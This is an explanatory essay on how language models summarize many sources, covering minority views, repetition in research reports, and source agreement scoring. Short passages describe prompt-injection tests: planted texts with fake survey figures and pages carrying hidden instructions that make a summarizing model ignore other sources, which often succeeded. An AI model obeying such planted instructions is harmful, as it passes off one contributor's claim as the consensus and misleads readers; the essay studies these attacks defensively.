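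Writing one summary for each side guarantees that both are represented. It also gives them about the same amount of space, however many people are on each side.

Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia argue in *Generative Social Choice* (2025) that if nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite, the majority opinion should get nine tenths of the space. Two statements of equal length would cover everybody, but a reader could easily think that opinion was evenly divided.

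Their method treats the length of the summary as a budget. A language model proposes a statement that many people should strongly support, and predicts who would support it. The statement is accepted only if

number of supporters ≥ length of the statement × number of people ÷ total length allowed

The method then sets aside enough supporters to pay for the statement and repeats the process with everyone else, gradually accepting weaker support.

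If a 100-word summary is divided equally among 100 patients, each gets one word. The six who can't use the app would get six words, enough for "Six of 100 can't use apps" but not for their reasons. In a 30-word summary, they would get fewer than two words, and their objection would disappear.

Meanwhile, the majority's point gets 94 words but needs only about ten, which can lead to repetition. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) describes the same problem in selecting existing comments rather than writing new statements. If every chosen comment has to represent about the same number of people, several may make the same point, so the paper adds a diversity requirement.

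Summaries should still give groups some space in proportion to their size. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) warns that ranking ideas purely by support lets the most popular ones monopolise the discussion. A group with a fifth of the participants should have about two of the top ten places, provided its members agree on enough ideas. This protects a minority of that size but does little for six people in 100.

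How much space each group should get depends on what the summary is for. If the clinic wants to know how popular the app is, the summary should focus on the 94. If it wants to know what could go wrong, the six deserve at least as much space, though this would be harder to defend if they objected only to something minor, such as the colour of the app's icon.

### Putting counts beside the views

Much of this conflict arises because readers take the length of a passage as a sign of how many people agree with it. A summary can avoid this by stating the numbers: "Ninety-four of 100 patients welcomed the app because it would save time on hold. Six can't use it because they are blind or have no smartphone." The two views get similar space, but readers can see that patients were not evenly divided.

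DeliberationBank didn't test this format. It instructed the models not to mention the number of participants and to use percentages for any statistics. A percentage would show how opinion was divided, but "6%" without a total could mean six people or 6,000.

Another remedy is to ask the model to count before it writes, but the evidence for this is mixed. In *REFER*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) told models to work out how many texts expressed each position and then write a summary that reflected those numbers. On one measure of unfairness, where lower is better, this improved GPT-4o-mini's score from 30.8 to 27.3 but worsened Llama 3.1 8B's from 28.0 to 33.9. Summaries also score better on this measure when they give each position space in proportion to its support, so the clinic summary above would score worse for giving the six patients a full sentence.

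Counts in a summary should come from an accurate tally of the responses. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) includes planted texts containing survey figures, such as 87% public support, and instructions for the model to ignore opposing views. A model that repeated such a figure would present one contributor's claim as the result of the consultation. Even a correct tally covers only the people who chose to respond, who may differ from the wider public.

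The UK government's tool, Consult, separates counting responses from writing about them. It generates a list of themes, which officials can edit, and then assigns each response to one or more of them. Makinson and colleagues tested it on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. Officials checked every response and left the tool's choices unchanged for 60% of them. The themes' order of popularity was nearly the same before and after the officials' changes.

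The individual counts were less reliable. On one question, the tool assigned 318 responses to the first theme and 277 to the second, while officials assigned 250 and 329, reversing the order of the top two themes. Some of this difference is ordinary disagreement, since two officials in an earlier test chose exactly the same themes only 62% of the time.

A more basic problem for rare views is that a view isn't counted if it has no theme. The tool used the label "Other" 47 times, while the officials used it 793 times. Some of the officials' uses were mistakes or marked negative comments, but others covered reasons that weren't on the list of themes. When the officials looked again, they found that most of these reasons had been in the tool's longer first list, before it was condensed.

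## Long research reports that repeat themselves

The summaries of Canada's consultation had six sentences each, which left little room for repetition. But research agents such as OpenAI's and Google's Deep Research spend several minutes searching the web and write reports of several thousand words. DroidRetriever's users complained about repeated content, but nobody counted the repeats. Some studies have tried to measure repetition in research reports.

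### How a report comes to say things twice

*Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (Fan, Niu and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three stages. The agent clarifies the request, often by asking the user questions, then plans and runs its searches, and finally writes the report. Many systems outline the report and research each section as a separate, smaller task.

Suppose a town council asks an AI agent for a report on subsidizing electric bikes, with sections on cost, health and traffic. The agent searches for each topic, and all three searches find the same trial, in which people who received a subsidized bike drove less. The trial is relevant to every section because cycling instead of driving saves fuel, gives people exercise and reduces traffic. If the agent writes the sections separately, it has to introduce the trial in each one. Each section reads well alone, but the report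 describes the same trial three times.

Repetition in the headphone reviews came from several sources agreeing, but a long research report can repeat itself with only one source. Fan and colleagues observe that research systems often rely too heavily on a few sources and reuse them from section to section with small changes in wording or angle.

*ReadingMachine* (Morrissey, 2026) describes a system that reads a whole collection of documents instead of searching it. The system extracted 17,752 claims from 152 documents on industrial policy, sorted them into 34 themes and summarized each theme independently. A claim could belong to several themes, so Morrissey expected the summaries to overlap.

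A model can repeat itself even when it is shown what it has already written. *Nomad* (Jia, Kamboj and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that explores a collection of documents and reports on what it finds. The agent writes one section at a time, with the outline and all the earlier sections in view. One sample report argues for hiring more health and care workers. A central fact in it is the World Health Organization's projection of a global shortage of 11 million health workers by 2030. The figure appears in the executive summary and in all five sections after it, including four times in the recommendations.

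Much of this repetition was already in the outline, which called for the figure in the introduction, a table of evidence and a scenario about closing the gap. The report relies on about five main facts and presents them as prose, a table, a scenario, recommendations and a timeline, so some repetition was almost inevitable.

Repetition can also make a weak claim look stronger. Before Nomad wrote this report, a separate model checked the evidence and warned that the effect on workers' share of national income was still an inference. The scenario nevertheless includes the claim, twice, that the new jobs would offset a fall of 0.3 percentage points. The timeline then includes an imagined assessment in September 2030 that "finds" the same 0.3 points. After seeing the number three times, a reader could easily take it for an established result.

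### Why a search for identical wording fails

The sample report rarely repeats itself word for word. The introduction has a "shortfall of 11 million health workers by 2030", and the table has "11 million additional workers needed by 2030". Both state the same fact but share no more than two words in a row, so a program that looks for repeated runs of five words would miss the repetition.

Searching for repeated numbers would catch this case but not a repeated argument. It would also flag places where the report uses the number for something new.

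Fan and colleagues therefore use an LLM judge to compare meaning. They note that judges often miss subtle repetition when they read a whole report at once, so they show the judge two paragraphs at a time. It scores each pair from 0 to 4:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 4 | Almost no repetition |
| 3 | One or two minor repeats |
| 2 | Several repeats that somewhat affect the reading |
| 1 | A large amount of repeated content |
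| 0 | Almost everything repeated |

The judge's instructions include worked examples. Two paragraphs that make the same points about teamwork in different words get a 1. There is no penalty for paragraphs on related topics if their content differs, or for a paragraph that adds something new to an earlier one.

The rules allow the same example to illustrate two different ideas, but one sample pair of paragraphs contradicts this. Both paragraphs mention the Boston Marathon, one to discuss physical endurance and the other to discuss mental toughness, yet the pair gets a 3 instead of a 4. A judge that follows this sample will take points off for harmless overlap.

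### Four commercial systems

A report's score is the average over its pairs:

score(r) = (1/n) × Σ score(pairᵢ)

A report with k paragraphs has n = k(k − 1)/2 pairs of paragraphs. Because this number grows quickly, Fan and colleagues scored at most 30 pairs per report. They also left out the first and last paragraphs, where they considered some repetition acceptable.

They collected reports from each of four systems on 100 requests in August and September 2025, and used GPT-4o as the judge. The table also gives the judge's rating, from 0 to 4, of how comprehensive the reports were. This rating is an overall impression and doesn't measure coverage of a fixed list of points.

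| System | Average length | Repetition score (higher = less repetition) | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1,245 tokens | 3.71 | 3.16 |
| OpenAI | 6,918 tokens | 3.52 | 3.57 |
| Qwen | 5,467 tokens | 3.50 | 3.80 |
| Gemini | 9,235 tokens | 3.15 | 3.65 |

Perplexity's reports were the shortest and least repetitive, but also the least comprehensive. Gemini's were the longest and most repetitive. But Qwen's reports were shorter and more comprehensive than OpenAI's and about as repetitive, so a more comprehensive report isn't necessarily more repetitive. Several of the researchers work at Alibaba, which makes Qwen. All four products have changed since then.

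To check the judge, three experts scored 120 of Qwen's reports. The judge's repetition scores differed from the experts' average by only 0.31 on the four-point scale, but Fan and colleagues had adjusted the judge's instructions to match the experts on those same reports. If most of the reports had scores near 3.5, a judge that gave every report 3.5 might have done about as well.

In another check, experts ranked three reports for each request, and the automatic scores gave exactly the same order 61% of the time, compared with 17% expected from guessing. But the rankings used scores for both quality and repetition, so the result doesn't show how well the automatic judge detects repetition alone.

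### What the average hides

Averaging the scores would hide repetition even if the judge scored every pair correctly. A 40-paragraph report has 780 pairs of paragraphs. If ten pairs are complete repeats and score 0, and the rest are clean and score 4, the average is 3.95.

Ten repeated pairs can also mean very different amounts of waste. Five copies of one paragraph make ten pairs, and a reader could skip four of the copies. Ten paragraphs that each appear twice also make ten pairs, but a reader could skip ten paragraphs.

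The last column of the table shows an alternative measure. It compares each paragraph with all the earlier ones, keeps the lowest score, and averages these over the report. (The first paragraph gets a 4.)

| Report of 40 paragraphs | Repeated pairs | Paragraphs a reader could skip | Average over pairs | Average of lowest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One paragraph appears five times | 10 | 4 | 3.95 | 3.60 |
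| Ten paragraphs appear twice | 10 | 10 | 3.95 | 3.00 |
| Every paragraph appears twice | 20 | 20 | 3.90 | 2.00 |

Half of the last report is a copy of the other half, yet its pairwise average is well above Perplexity's 3.71. The average also rises as reports get longer, even when the share of repeated text stays the same. A ten-paragraph report in which every paragraph appears twice has five repeats among 45 pairs and scores 3.56.

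Since the four commercial systems all scored below 3.90, their scores probably reflect slight overlap between many pairs more than a few outright copies, but the average can't confirm this. Gemini's 3.15 could mean that 85% of its pairs had a minor repeat, which would make a report a little tiresome, or that 21% were complete repeats and the others had none, in which case the report would need rewriting.

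Scoring only 30 pairs makes copies even easier to miss. If a program picks 30 of the 780 pairs at random, it has a 67% chance of picking none of the ten repeats, and the report then gets a perfect 4. If it picks one, the score is 3.87. Gemini's reports had an average of 29.5 scored pairs, so nearly all must have reached the 30-pair limit.

### Scoring sections instead of paragraphs

Jia and colleagues adapted this method for Nomad and called the result "distinctness". They compare whole sections. Before scoring, they remove the title, the executive summary, sections with titles that mark them as conclusions, sections under 200 characters, and sections that are mostly web addresses. They score up to 30 random pairs of the remaining sections on the same 0-to-4 scale and multiply the average by 25.

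They also describe three additions that address the weakness of the average: a count of pairs that score 0 or 1, a list of the worst pairs with the judge's explanations, and the full distribution of scores. With these, a reader could tell a report with two copied sections from one with mild overlap throughout. But the published results include only the averages.

Jia and colleagues compared Nomad with GPT Researcher, an open-source agent, and OpenAI's o3-deep-research. Each system wrote 35 reports for each of four tests. The table shows distinctness and, in brackets, a judge's score for how broadly the sections covered the topic, both out of 100.

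| Subject and material | GPT Researcher | o3-deep-research | Nomad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global health and development, supplied documents | 71.9 (70.4) | 73.0 (81.8) | 61.1 (67.6) |
| Global health and development, web search | 75.4 (68.3) | 71.3 (80.8) | 56.7 (68.8) |
| AI agents, supplied documents | 85.8 (67.2) | 69.9 (79.5) | 63.6 (69.4) |
| AI agents, web search | 85.7 (64.8) | 70.5 (80.9) | 57.2 (69.2) |

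Nomad repeated itself the most in all four tests, which Jia and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness. GPT Researcher used the same main model, OpenAI's o3, so the model can't explain why Nomad repeated itself more. A more likely reason is that each Nomad report develops a single finding, as with the health workers, while the other systems cover the whole subject and have more material. The o3-deep-research reports were broader and less repetitive than Nomad's.

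These scores can't be compared directly with those from Fan and colleagues, because the requests and set-ups were different and two long sections have more opportunities to overlap than two paragraphs. On the original scale, o3-deep-research would score between 2.8 and 2.9, while OpenAI's system received 3.52 in the earlier study.

Nomad's reports repeated each other much less than o3-deep-research's did. Given the same goal repeatedly, o3-deep-research kept writing about a "polycrisis" in health and development, while Nomad's reports ranged from malaria data to fish stocks. Jia and colleagues compared the titles and executive summaries on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. Nomad scored 0.40 to 0.54 and o3-deep-research 0.10 to 0.13.

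When Nomad generates new ideas, it scores each one higher the more it differs from what it has already explored, much as maximal marginal relevance does for passages. Removing the module that generates and scores these ideas reduced variety between reports to between 0.25 and 0.38, but increased the breadth of individual reports in all four tests. Nomad has no equivalent check on whether a new section repeats an earlier one.

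A stronger model didn't solve the problem of repetition within reports. When Jia and colleagues used GPT-5 instead of o3 to explore the material, the reports covered more ground, with breadth rising by 7 to 11 points in the four tests, but they also repeated themselves more, with distinctness falling by 4 to 7 points.

### Restatement that helps the reader

Some repetition is useful. Many people read only the executive summary, so it has to repeat the main findings. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) exempts recaps and summaries from its criterion for repetition.

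ReadingMachine repeats some claims on purpose. It writes a separate part for each research question, and Morrissey wants people to be able to read one part without the others, as they often do with literature reviews. Someone in a finance ministry who turns straight to Nomad's recommendations likewise needs to know how large the shortage of health workers is.

A report may also have to repeat a fact in order to use it. Nomad's scenario multiplies the 11 million jobs by 3.4, the number of other jobs that each health job is supposed to support, and gets about 37 million. Readers couldn't follow the calculation without the 11 million. The evidence table, however, repeats the 11 million figure right after the introduction and adds little.

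In the report on electric bikes, the health section could refer to "the subsidy trial described above" and go straight to its findings on exercise. Describing the trial in full again would waste a paragraph.

Exempting sections by position or title is a crude way to make this distinction. Nomad's filter removes any section called "key takeaways", for example, so a report could end every chapter with one and lose no points, even if the repetition made it tedious to read.

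### Outlines, running records and final edits

The easiest remedy is to check the outline for overlap before writing. *AgentCPM-Report* (2026) alternates between writing and expanding its outline, and instructs the model not to add subsections that duplicate other sections. *Incremental Open-Ended Deep Research with Structured Harness* (2026) prepares up to three chapters at once and has the model watch for duplication in the outline as it works.

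This should catch two sections on the same topic, but it can easily miss two sections that need the same fact. "Cost", "health" and "traffic" look like separate subjects, even when all three sections will cite the same trial.

Another remedy is to keep a record of what the report already contains. *TVIR* (Ma, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes a report's sections in order. For each new section, the model receives the titles, summaries and structure of the earlier ones, partly to reduce repetition. This record is much shorter than the full text, but the model couldn't tell from a summary such as "discusses the benefits of subsidies" that it had already described the trial.

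Ma and colleagues measured the effects of removing three other parts of their agent, but they didn't test the record. They also scored conciseness only as part of general writing quality. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent scored 69.9 out of 100 for writing quality, compared with 69.4 for the same model with ordinary web search. It scored 81.1 against 79.3 on a checklist of what the task required, which is closer to a measure of coverage. The two systems differed in many ways, so these gaps don't show whether the record helped.

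The last remedy is to edit the finished report. The agent in *Incremental Open-Ended Deep Research with Structured Harness* rereads the assembled chapters for consistency and coherence. The final step in Ma and colleagues' system handles only references and figures, so it would leave a repeated paragraph in place.

ReadingMachine has an optional pass to reduce repetition. A model goes through the theme summaries in order, with access to the earlier ones, and replaces repeated material with cross-references. It is instructed to keep all the substance, but Morrissey warns that it may lose minor points, especially those the system had just restored after omitting them earlier. Users therefore choose between a more complete version and a more readable one.

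That warning is plausible because ReadingMachine lost information in another step that rewrites text. When a model rewrote summaries to put omitted claims back in, about a third of the citations disappeared from the report. Telling the model to restore the missing citations recovered only about a third of them. Having the model propose changes to individual sentences and letting an ordinary program insert them worked better. The final report cited 137 of the 152 documents.

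The same approach might make it safer to remove repetition. A model could list the sentences to delete or shorten, and a program could change only those. Asking an agent to revise the whole text seems riskier, since *Beyond Single-shot Writing* concludes that research agents are unreliable when they revise reports over several rounds.

No published experiment seems to compare reports produced with and without one of these remedies and measure both repetition and coverage. Morrissey leaves formal evaluation of ReadingMachine to future work, and Jia and colleagues do the same for the effect of Nomad's outline. If a test measured only repetition, an editor that deleted half of a report could score very well. A fair test would start from the same draft each time, count the repeated statements before and after editing, and check both versions against a fixed list of required points.

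## What happens when more sources are added

Adding a source may bring in facts that the other sources lack, and some of the phone assistant's users thought that more sources would guard against bias. But each added source also makes the input longer and gives the model another author to compare with the rest. A tenth review of the headphones, for example, might be the only one to mention that the hinge breaks. To report this, the model has to find one remark in ten reviews and keep track of which reviewer's hinge broke.

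A test that only adds pages can't show which of these changes made a summary better or worse, so some researchers have tried to vary them separately.

### The same amount of text in fewer documents

Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025), in *More Documents, Same Length*, changed the number of documents but kept the total length fixed. They used 2,417 questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. They illustrate these with a question about the average summer temperature in the state that hosted the 1904 Olympics. To answer it, the model has to find in separate documents that St. Louis hosted the Games, that St. Louis is in Missouri, and how warm Missouri is in summer.

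Each question comes with 20 paragraphs from different articles. Two to four of them contain the necessary facts, and the others are on related subjects. The researchers removed the others in stages, leaving 15 paragraphs, then 10, then 8, and finally only those with the necessary facts. At each stage they lengthened the remaining paragraphs with neighbouring text from the same articles, so that the total length stayed the same and the necessary facts stayed in about the same position.

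The tests used a large and a small version each of Llama 3.1, Qwen2 and Gemma 2, all now outdated. Almost all the models scored higher with fewer documents, by 5% to 10% on average. The effect was weaker in the small versions. Qwen2 was the exception, with similar scores for every number of documents and slightly higher ones for 8 and 10.

The harm may have come from misleading material, though, rather than from the number of documents. Levy and colleagues removed paragraphs that had come from a search for text related to the question, and replaced them with whatever text stood next to the remaining paragraphs. The 20-document version therefore probably contained more misleading material.

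Another of their tests supports this explanation. When they used random Wikipedia paragraphs as the unhelpful documents, the large models did better as the number of documents rose. If the number of documents alone were harmful, random ones should have made the results worse too. It seems easier for a model to ignore a page on an unrelated topic than one that nearly answers the question.

Length also mattered. All the models scored much higher when they received only the helpful paragraphs. These results are for short-answer questions, not summaries.

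### Counting across thousands of items

Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, tested newer models on much larger sets. They gave 16 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, up to 2,000 short items at a time and asked for a total, such as the number of positive film reviews. They used only items that every model had classified correctly when given each one separately.

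The models got slightly worse at around 20 to 100 items and noticeably worse above 200. With 2,000 items, they gave the right total less than 20% of the time. The number of items affected the results more than the length of the text did, and shuffling the items made little difference.

The scoring exaggerates the collapse, because an answer counted as correct only if the total was exactly right. Suppose a model misclassifies one item in 1,000, however many it reads, and any mistake makes the total wrong. It would get the total right 90% of the time for 100 items (0.999¹⁰⁰) but only 14% of the time for 2,000. A constant error rate could explain much of the decline.

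Misreading one film review in 1,000 would hardly affect a summary, but it would make an exact count wrong. For a count, it's safer to have the model classify each review separately and let an ordinary program add up the results.

### Unsupported points in summaries of two to ten documents

In *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) varied the number of documents to be summarized. Using an existing collection, they built two benchmarks, one of news articles and one of conversations, such as medical appointments and debates. The documents average about 750 words. A model had generated them from lists of facts and opinions, so the researchers knew what each one contained.

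The experiment used 500 sets of documents at each size (2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 documents). GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2 72B, which newer models have since replaced, had to write a bulleted summary of one subtopic. A bullet point counted as "hallucinated" if it matched none of the expected points for that subtopic.

By this measure, which also counts errors other than inventions, up to 45% of the content in news summaries and up to 75% in conversation summaries was hallucinated. Members of the team read more than 700 bullet points from summaries of two documents. Most of the errors they found were vague, repeated or off-topic statements, much of which would count as irrelevance or repetition by the measures used earlier. Of GPT-4o's 55 errors on news articles, none were fabrications, 62% were too general or added nothing, 53% broke the instructions and 22% distorted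 a detail, with some errors in more than one category.

The distorted details included blurred viewpoints, in which a model turned one person's opinion into a general claim.

Errors became more common towards the end of a summary, where some models added a "takeaway" that only repeated the main point. Across the first three bullets, however, errors became less common, because the models often began with general remarks. Keeping only the first five bullets improved the balance between coverage and errors by 0.4 to 2.5 percentage points. Using a language model to detect and delete repeated bullets hardly changed that balance, and made it slightly worse for news.

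Going from 2 documents to 10 changed the share of bad bullets by no more than about 5 percentage points for most models, though it rose by up to 10 for Gemini. Coverage fell substantially because the list of expected points grew faster than the summaries did. For example, a model that always writes six bullets can cover everything if two articles contain six points, but only half if ten articles contain twelve, even though the reader learns six things in both cases. Falling coverage therefore doesn't prove that the longer input confused the model.

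When asked about a subtopic that none of the documents discussed, GPT-4o still wrote a summary in up to 44% of cases and GPT-3.5 in up to 79%. Models did this more often as the number of documents rose, which is worrying for anyone who adds sources as a safeguard. The reason may be that a larger set almost always contains something that seems close enough to the subtopic.

The models also made more errors when asked to include only information that appeared in at least two documents, mostly by including points from just one. A user who asks for "only what several sources confirm" may therefore get claims that only one source made.

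Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment with the models of 2026. The nearest recent evidence is about the length of the source. Liu and colleagues compared human and AI summaries of scientific papers and found that the human summaries' lead in faithfulness, on a five-point scale, grew from 0.26 points for the shortest third of papers to 0.57 for the longest. Each summary covered a single paper, so the number of sources can't explain the difference.

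Studies that sort existing test sets by the number of sources have produced conflicting results. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) reports that scores fell with more sources for news but rose for scientific texts, at least for the models trained in that study. *Can one size fit all?* (2025) reports only weak and inconsistent links between the number of sources and factual accuracy. Events covered by ten articles differ in other ways from those covered by two, so these comparisons are much weaker evidence than the experiments.

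### Reading the same sources again

A system can read the same sources several times instead of adding more. *Multi2* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from a summarization workshop, describes a system that writes up to six drafts from the same documents, each with a differently worded prompt, and then combines them.

Coverage here is the share of facts from a human-written summary that the model's summary also contained. For news, a single draft scored 47.1%. When GPT-4o-mini merged six drafts with access to the original documents, the score rose to 54.6%. Merging the drafts without the documents gave 51.7%, and picking the best draft gave only 48.3%. The gains mostly levelled off at about five drafts.

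This can recover points that one draft missed, but not points that the search never found.

### Five copies of one press release

Suppose five news sites reprint the statement in which the drug company from the earlier example blamed its supplier for the impurity. A summary could accurately report that five outlets carried this explanation, but all five rely on the company's statement, so if the company was wrong, they are all wrong.

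Agreement between pages can be much stronger evidence when the pages are independent than when they copied one another. Suppose a reader starts with even odds on a yes-or-no fact, and a typical page gets such facts right 80% of the time. One page in favour makes the odds 4 to 1. Five independent pages that agree make them 1,024 to 1 (4⁵), a probability of 99.9%. If four of the pages copied the fifth without checking it, the odds stay at 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

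Many sources are only partly independent. Five reviewers might test the headphones separately, but on samples that the manufacturer chose. If they all estimate the battery life and each pair's errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of n estimates is worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, five reviews are worth about 1.7 independent reviews, and a hundred are still worth fewer than 2. One reviewer who bought the headphones in a shop would add more than dozens who received them from the manufacturer.

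Copies can also affect what a summary includes, because models tend to favour points that many sources share. Five reprints could therefore cause a summary to leave out the one article that traced the impurity to the company's own plant.

### Scoring sources by how well they agree

Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, use agreement more carefully. Their method, Truthful Text Summarization (TTS), scores each source against the others and discards those with low scores before writing the summary. It has five steps:

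1. Divide the sources at random into two groups.
2. Have a model summarize each group and break each summary into atomic claims.
3. Have the model record whether each source supports, contradicts or takes no position on each claim.
4. Score each source using only the claims from the other group, so that it can't influence the claims used to judge it.
5. Remove sources that score below a threshold, usually 0.06, and summarize the rest.

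Simply counting agreements would reward pages that give the same answer to everything. TTS therefore compares how often two sources agree about the same claim with how often their positions match on different claims. For sources i and j and claim k, the score is

S(rᵢₖ, rⱼₖ) − S(rᵢₗ, rⱼₘ)

where r is a source's position on a claim, l and m are two other claims, and S is 1 if both sources support or both contradict, and 0 otherwise. The method averages this over all the claims and all the other sources.

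The table gives the expected scores for some simple pairs. Half of the claims are true except in the last row.

| Pair of sources | Agreement on the same claim | Agreement across different claims | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both accurate | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both contradict everything | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One accurate, one contradicts everything | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Two copies of a false story that supports half the claims and contradicts the rest | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
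| Both accurate, and every claim is true | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The method catches pages that always contradict other pages, but two copies of a false story score as well as two accurate sources. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that near-duplicates violate their assumption that sources are independent, and suggest removing them first. That would catch a reprinted press release, but it might miss five articles that reword the same statement.

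The last row is a problem too. If every source is honest and supports every claim, they all score 0 and fall below the threshold. A working system would have to recognize this case and keep the sources.

### Results with deceptive sources

Jiang and colleagues tested TTS on two sets of questions, with seven pages for each question. Four pages were full paraphrases of a correct answer, and one was correct but very short. The other two gave the same wrong answer, and one of these also contained instructions meant to make the summarizing model ignore the other pages. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the pages, and the smaller Flash-Lite summarized them.

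| Method | Correct answers, Natural Questions | Correct answers, ClashEval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary | 25.1% | 15.6% |
| Model told to include only majority claims | 27.5% | 30.2% |
| Claims without majority support removed | 38.6% | 38.4% |
| TTS | 72.3% | 77.1% |

The ordinary summary was usually wrong even though five of the seven pages had the right answer. Extra correct sources therefore did little to protect against one page that could manipulate the model. Removing that page before the final summary worked much better than telling the model to follow the majority.

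However, the four good pages were paraphrases of one text, so they agreed for the same reason as the five reprints of the press release. The experiment shows that TTS can find the largest group of pages that contain the same detailed account, which in this case was true by design. If the original text had been wrong, its paraphrases would presumably have scored just as well.

The short page was correct but averaged 0.039 on Natural Questions, below the threshold. A source that supports or contradicts few claims can match the others on only those few, so the method can discard a brief page that contains an important fact.

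Another test added four pages that contradicted every claim. A simple majority rule gave these pages the highest scores, and its summaries answered 9.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 74.2% for TTS. But the truthful pages now scored only about 0.03. They passed because Jiang and colleagues had lowered the threshold to 0.01, so the right threshold depends on the other pages in the group.

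They also tested 43 questions with real web pages, adding hidden instructions and, where necessary, a deceptive page. TTS raised accuracy from 46.3% to 65.9%, which is only about eight more correct answers. The deceptive pages scored 0.047 on average, almost the same as the 0.049 for the weakest group of truthful pages. The scores may therefore separate real sources less clearly than generated ones.

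### When the lone source is right

TTS doesn't penalize a source for mentioning something that the others leave out. If only one owner reports a broken hinge, the others take no position on it. The hinge can still appear in the summary if that owner's review scores well enough on other claims.

A direct contradiction between sources is harder to handle. Jiang and colleagues consider a case where ten sources assert one thing and one asserts the opposite, and they see no reason to favour the single source without other information. That is reasonable if the ten sources are independent, but not if they all reprint the drug company's statement and the single source is a reporter who has spoken to the FDA's investigators.

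Whether the reporter's article is kept depends on how many other claims it disputes. In their model, contradicting a share φ of the claims that the other sources accept multiplies the expected score by about 1 − 2φ. The full truthful pages averaged about 0.107 on Natural Questions, so a similar article could dispute about a fifth of the claims before its score fell below 0.06. An article that disputes only the cause of the impurity would probably pass, while a long investigation that challenges the company's whole account might not. Removing that investigation would resolve the conflict, without telling readers, before the model writes the final summary.

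They suggest giving trusted sources more weight. However, they apply the weight to the sources a page is compared with, not to the page itself. An official FDA report would lower the scores of the ten reprints, but its own score would still come from comparing it with them. To protect the report, a system would need a separate rule, such as always keeping official reports or always showing both sides of a conflict.

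### Choosing the next source

Replacing a poor source can help without adding any text. In *MSRS*, Phanse, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked models questions whose answers were spread over several chapters of a story. The first eight results of a keyword search included 23% of the necessary chapters, compared with 50% for a neural retriever, GritLM-7B. Summaries based on GritLM-7B's results scored 57.4 instead of 42.9 on one automatic measure of quality, and 49.1 instead of 38.5 on another. The models still had difficulty combining the chapters when given exactly the right ones, although reasoning models did significantly better than others.

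In *From Keyterms to Context*, Achkar, Murugaboopathy and colleagues (2025) compared summarizing a representative selection of scientific papers with summarizing the full set in stages. The selection tended to give better results, but using the full set may have had an advantage on larger topics. They describe these results as preliminary.

An added source is most useful when it contains a required point that the others lack, or independent evidence on a point still in doubt. The headphone summary shows how much candidate sources can differ.

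| Page to add | What it offers | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| An owner's report of a broken hinge | A missing point | Fills an omission, if the model uses it |
| A separate battery test in the cold | Independent evidence | Confirms or challenges the 9 hours |
| A reprint of the maker's press release | Nothing new | More repetition, and false support for the maker |
| A review of last year's model | Facts about a similar product | May add wrong details |

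Stopping once several new pages have added nothing works for common points but can easily miss rare ones. If the clinic that wanted to replace its phone line read 20 of its 100 responses at random, there would be a 25% chance that none came from the six patients who can't use an app. All 20 people might say the same thing about waiting on hold, and the manager would have no sign that anything was missing.
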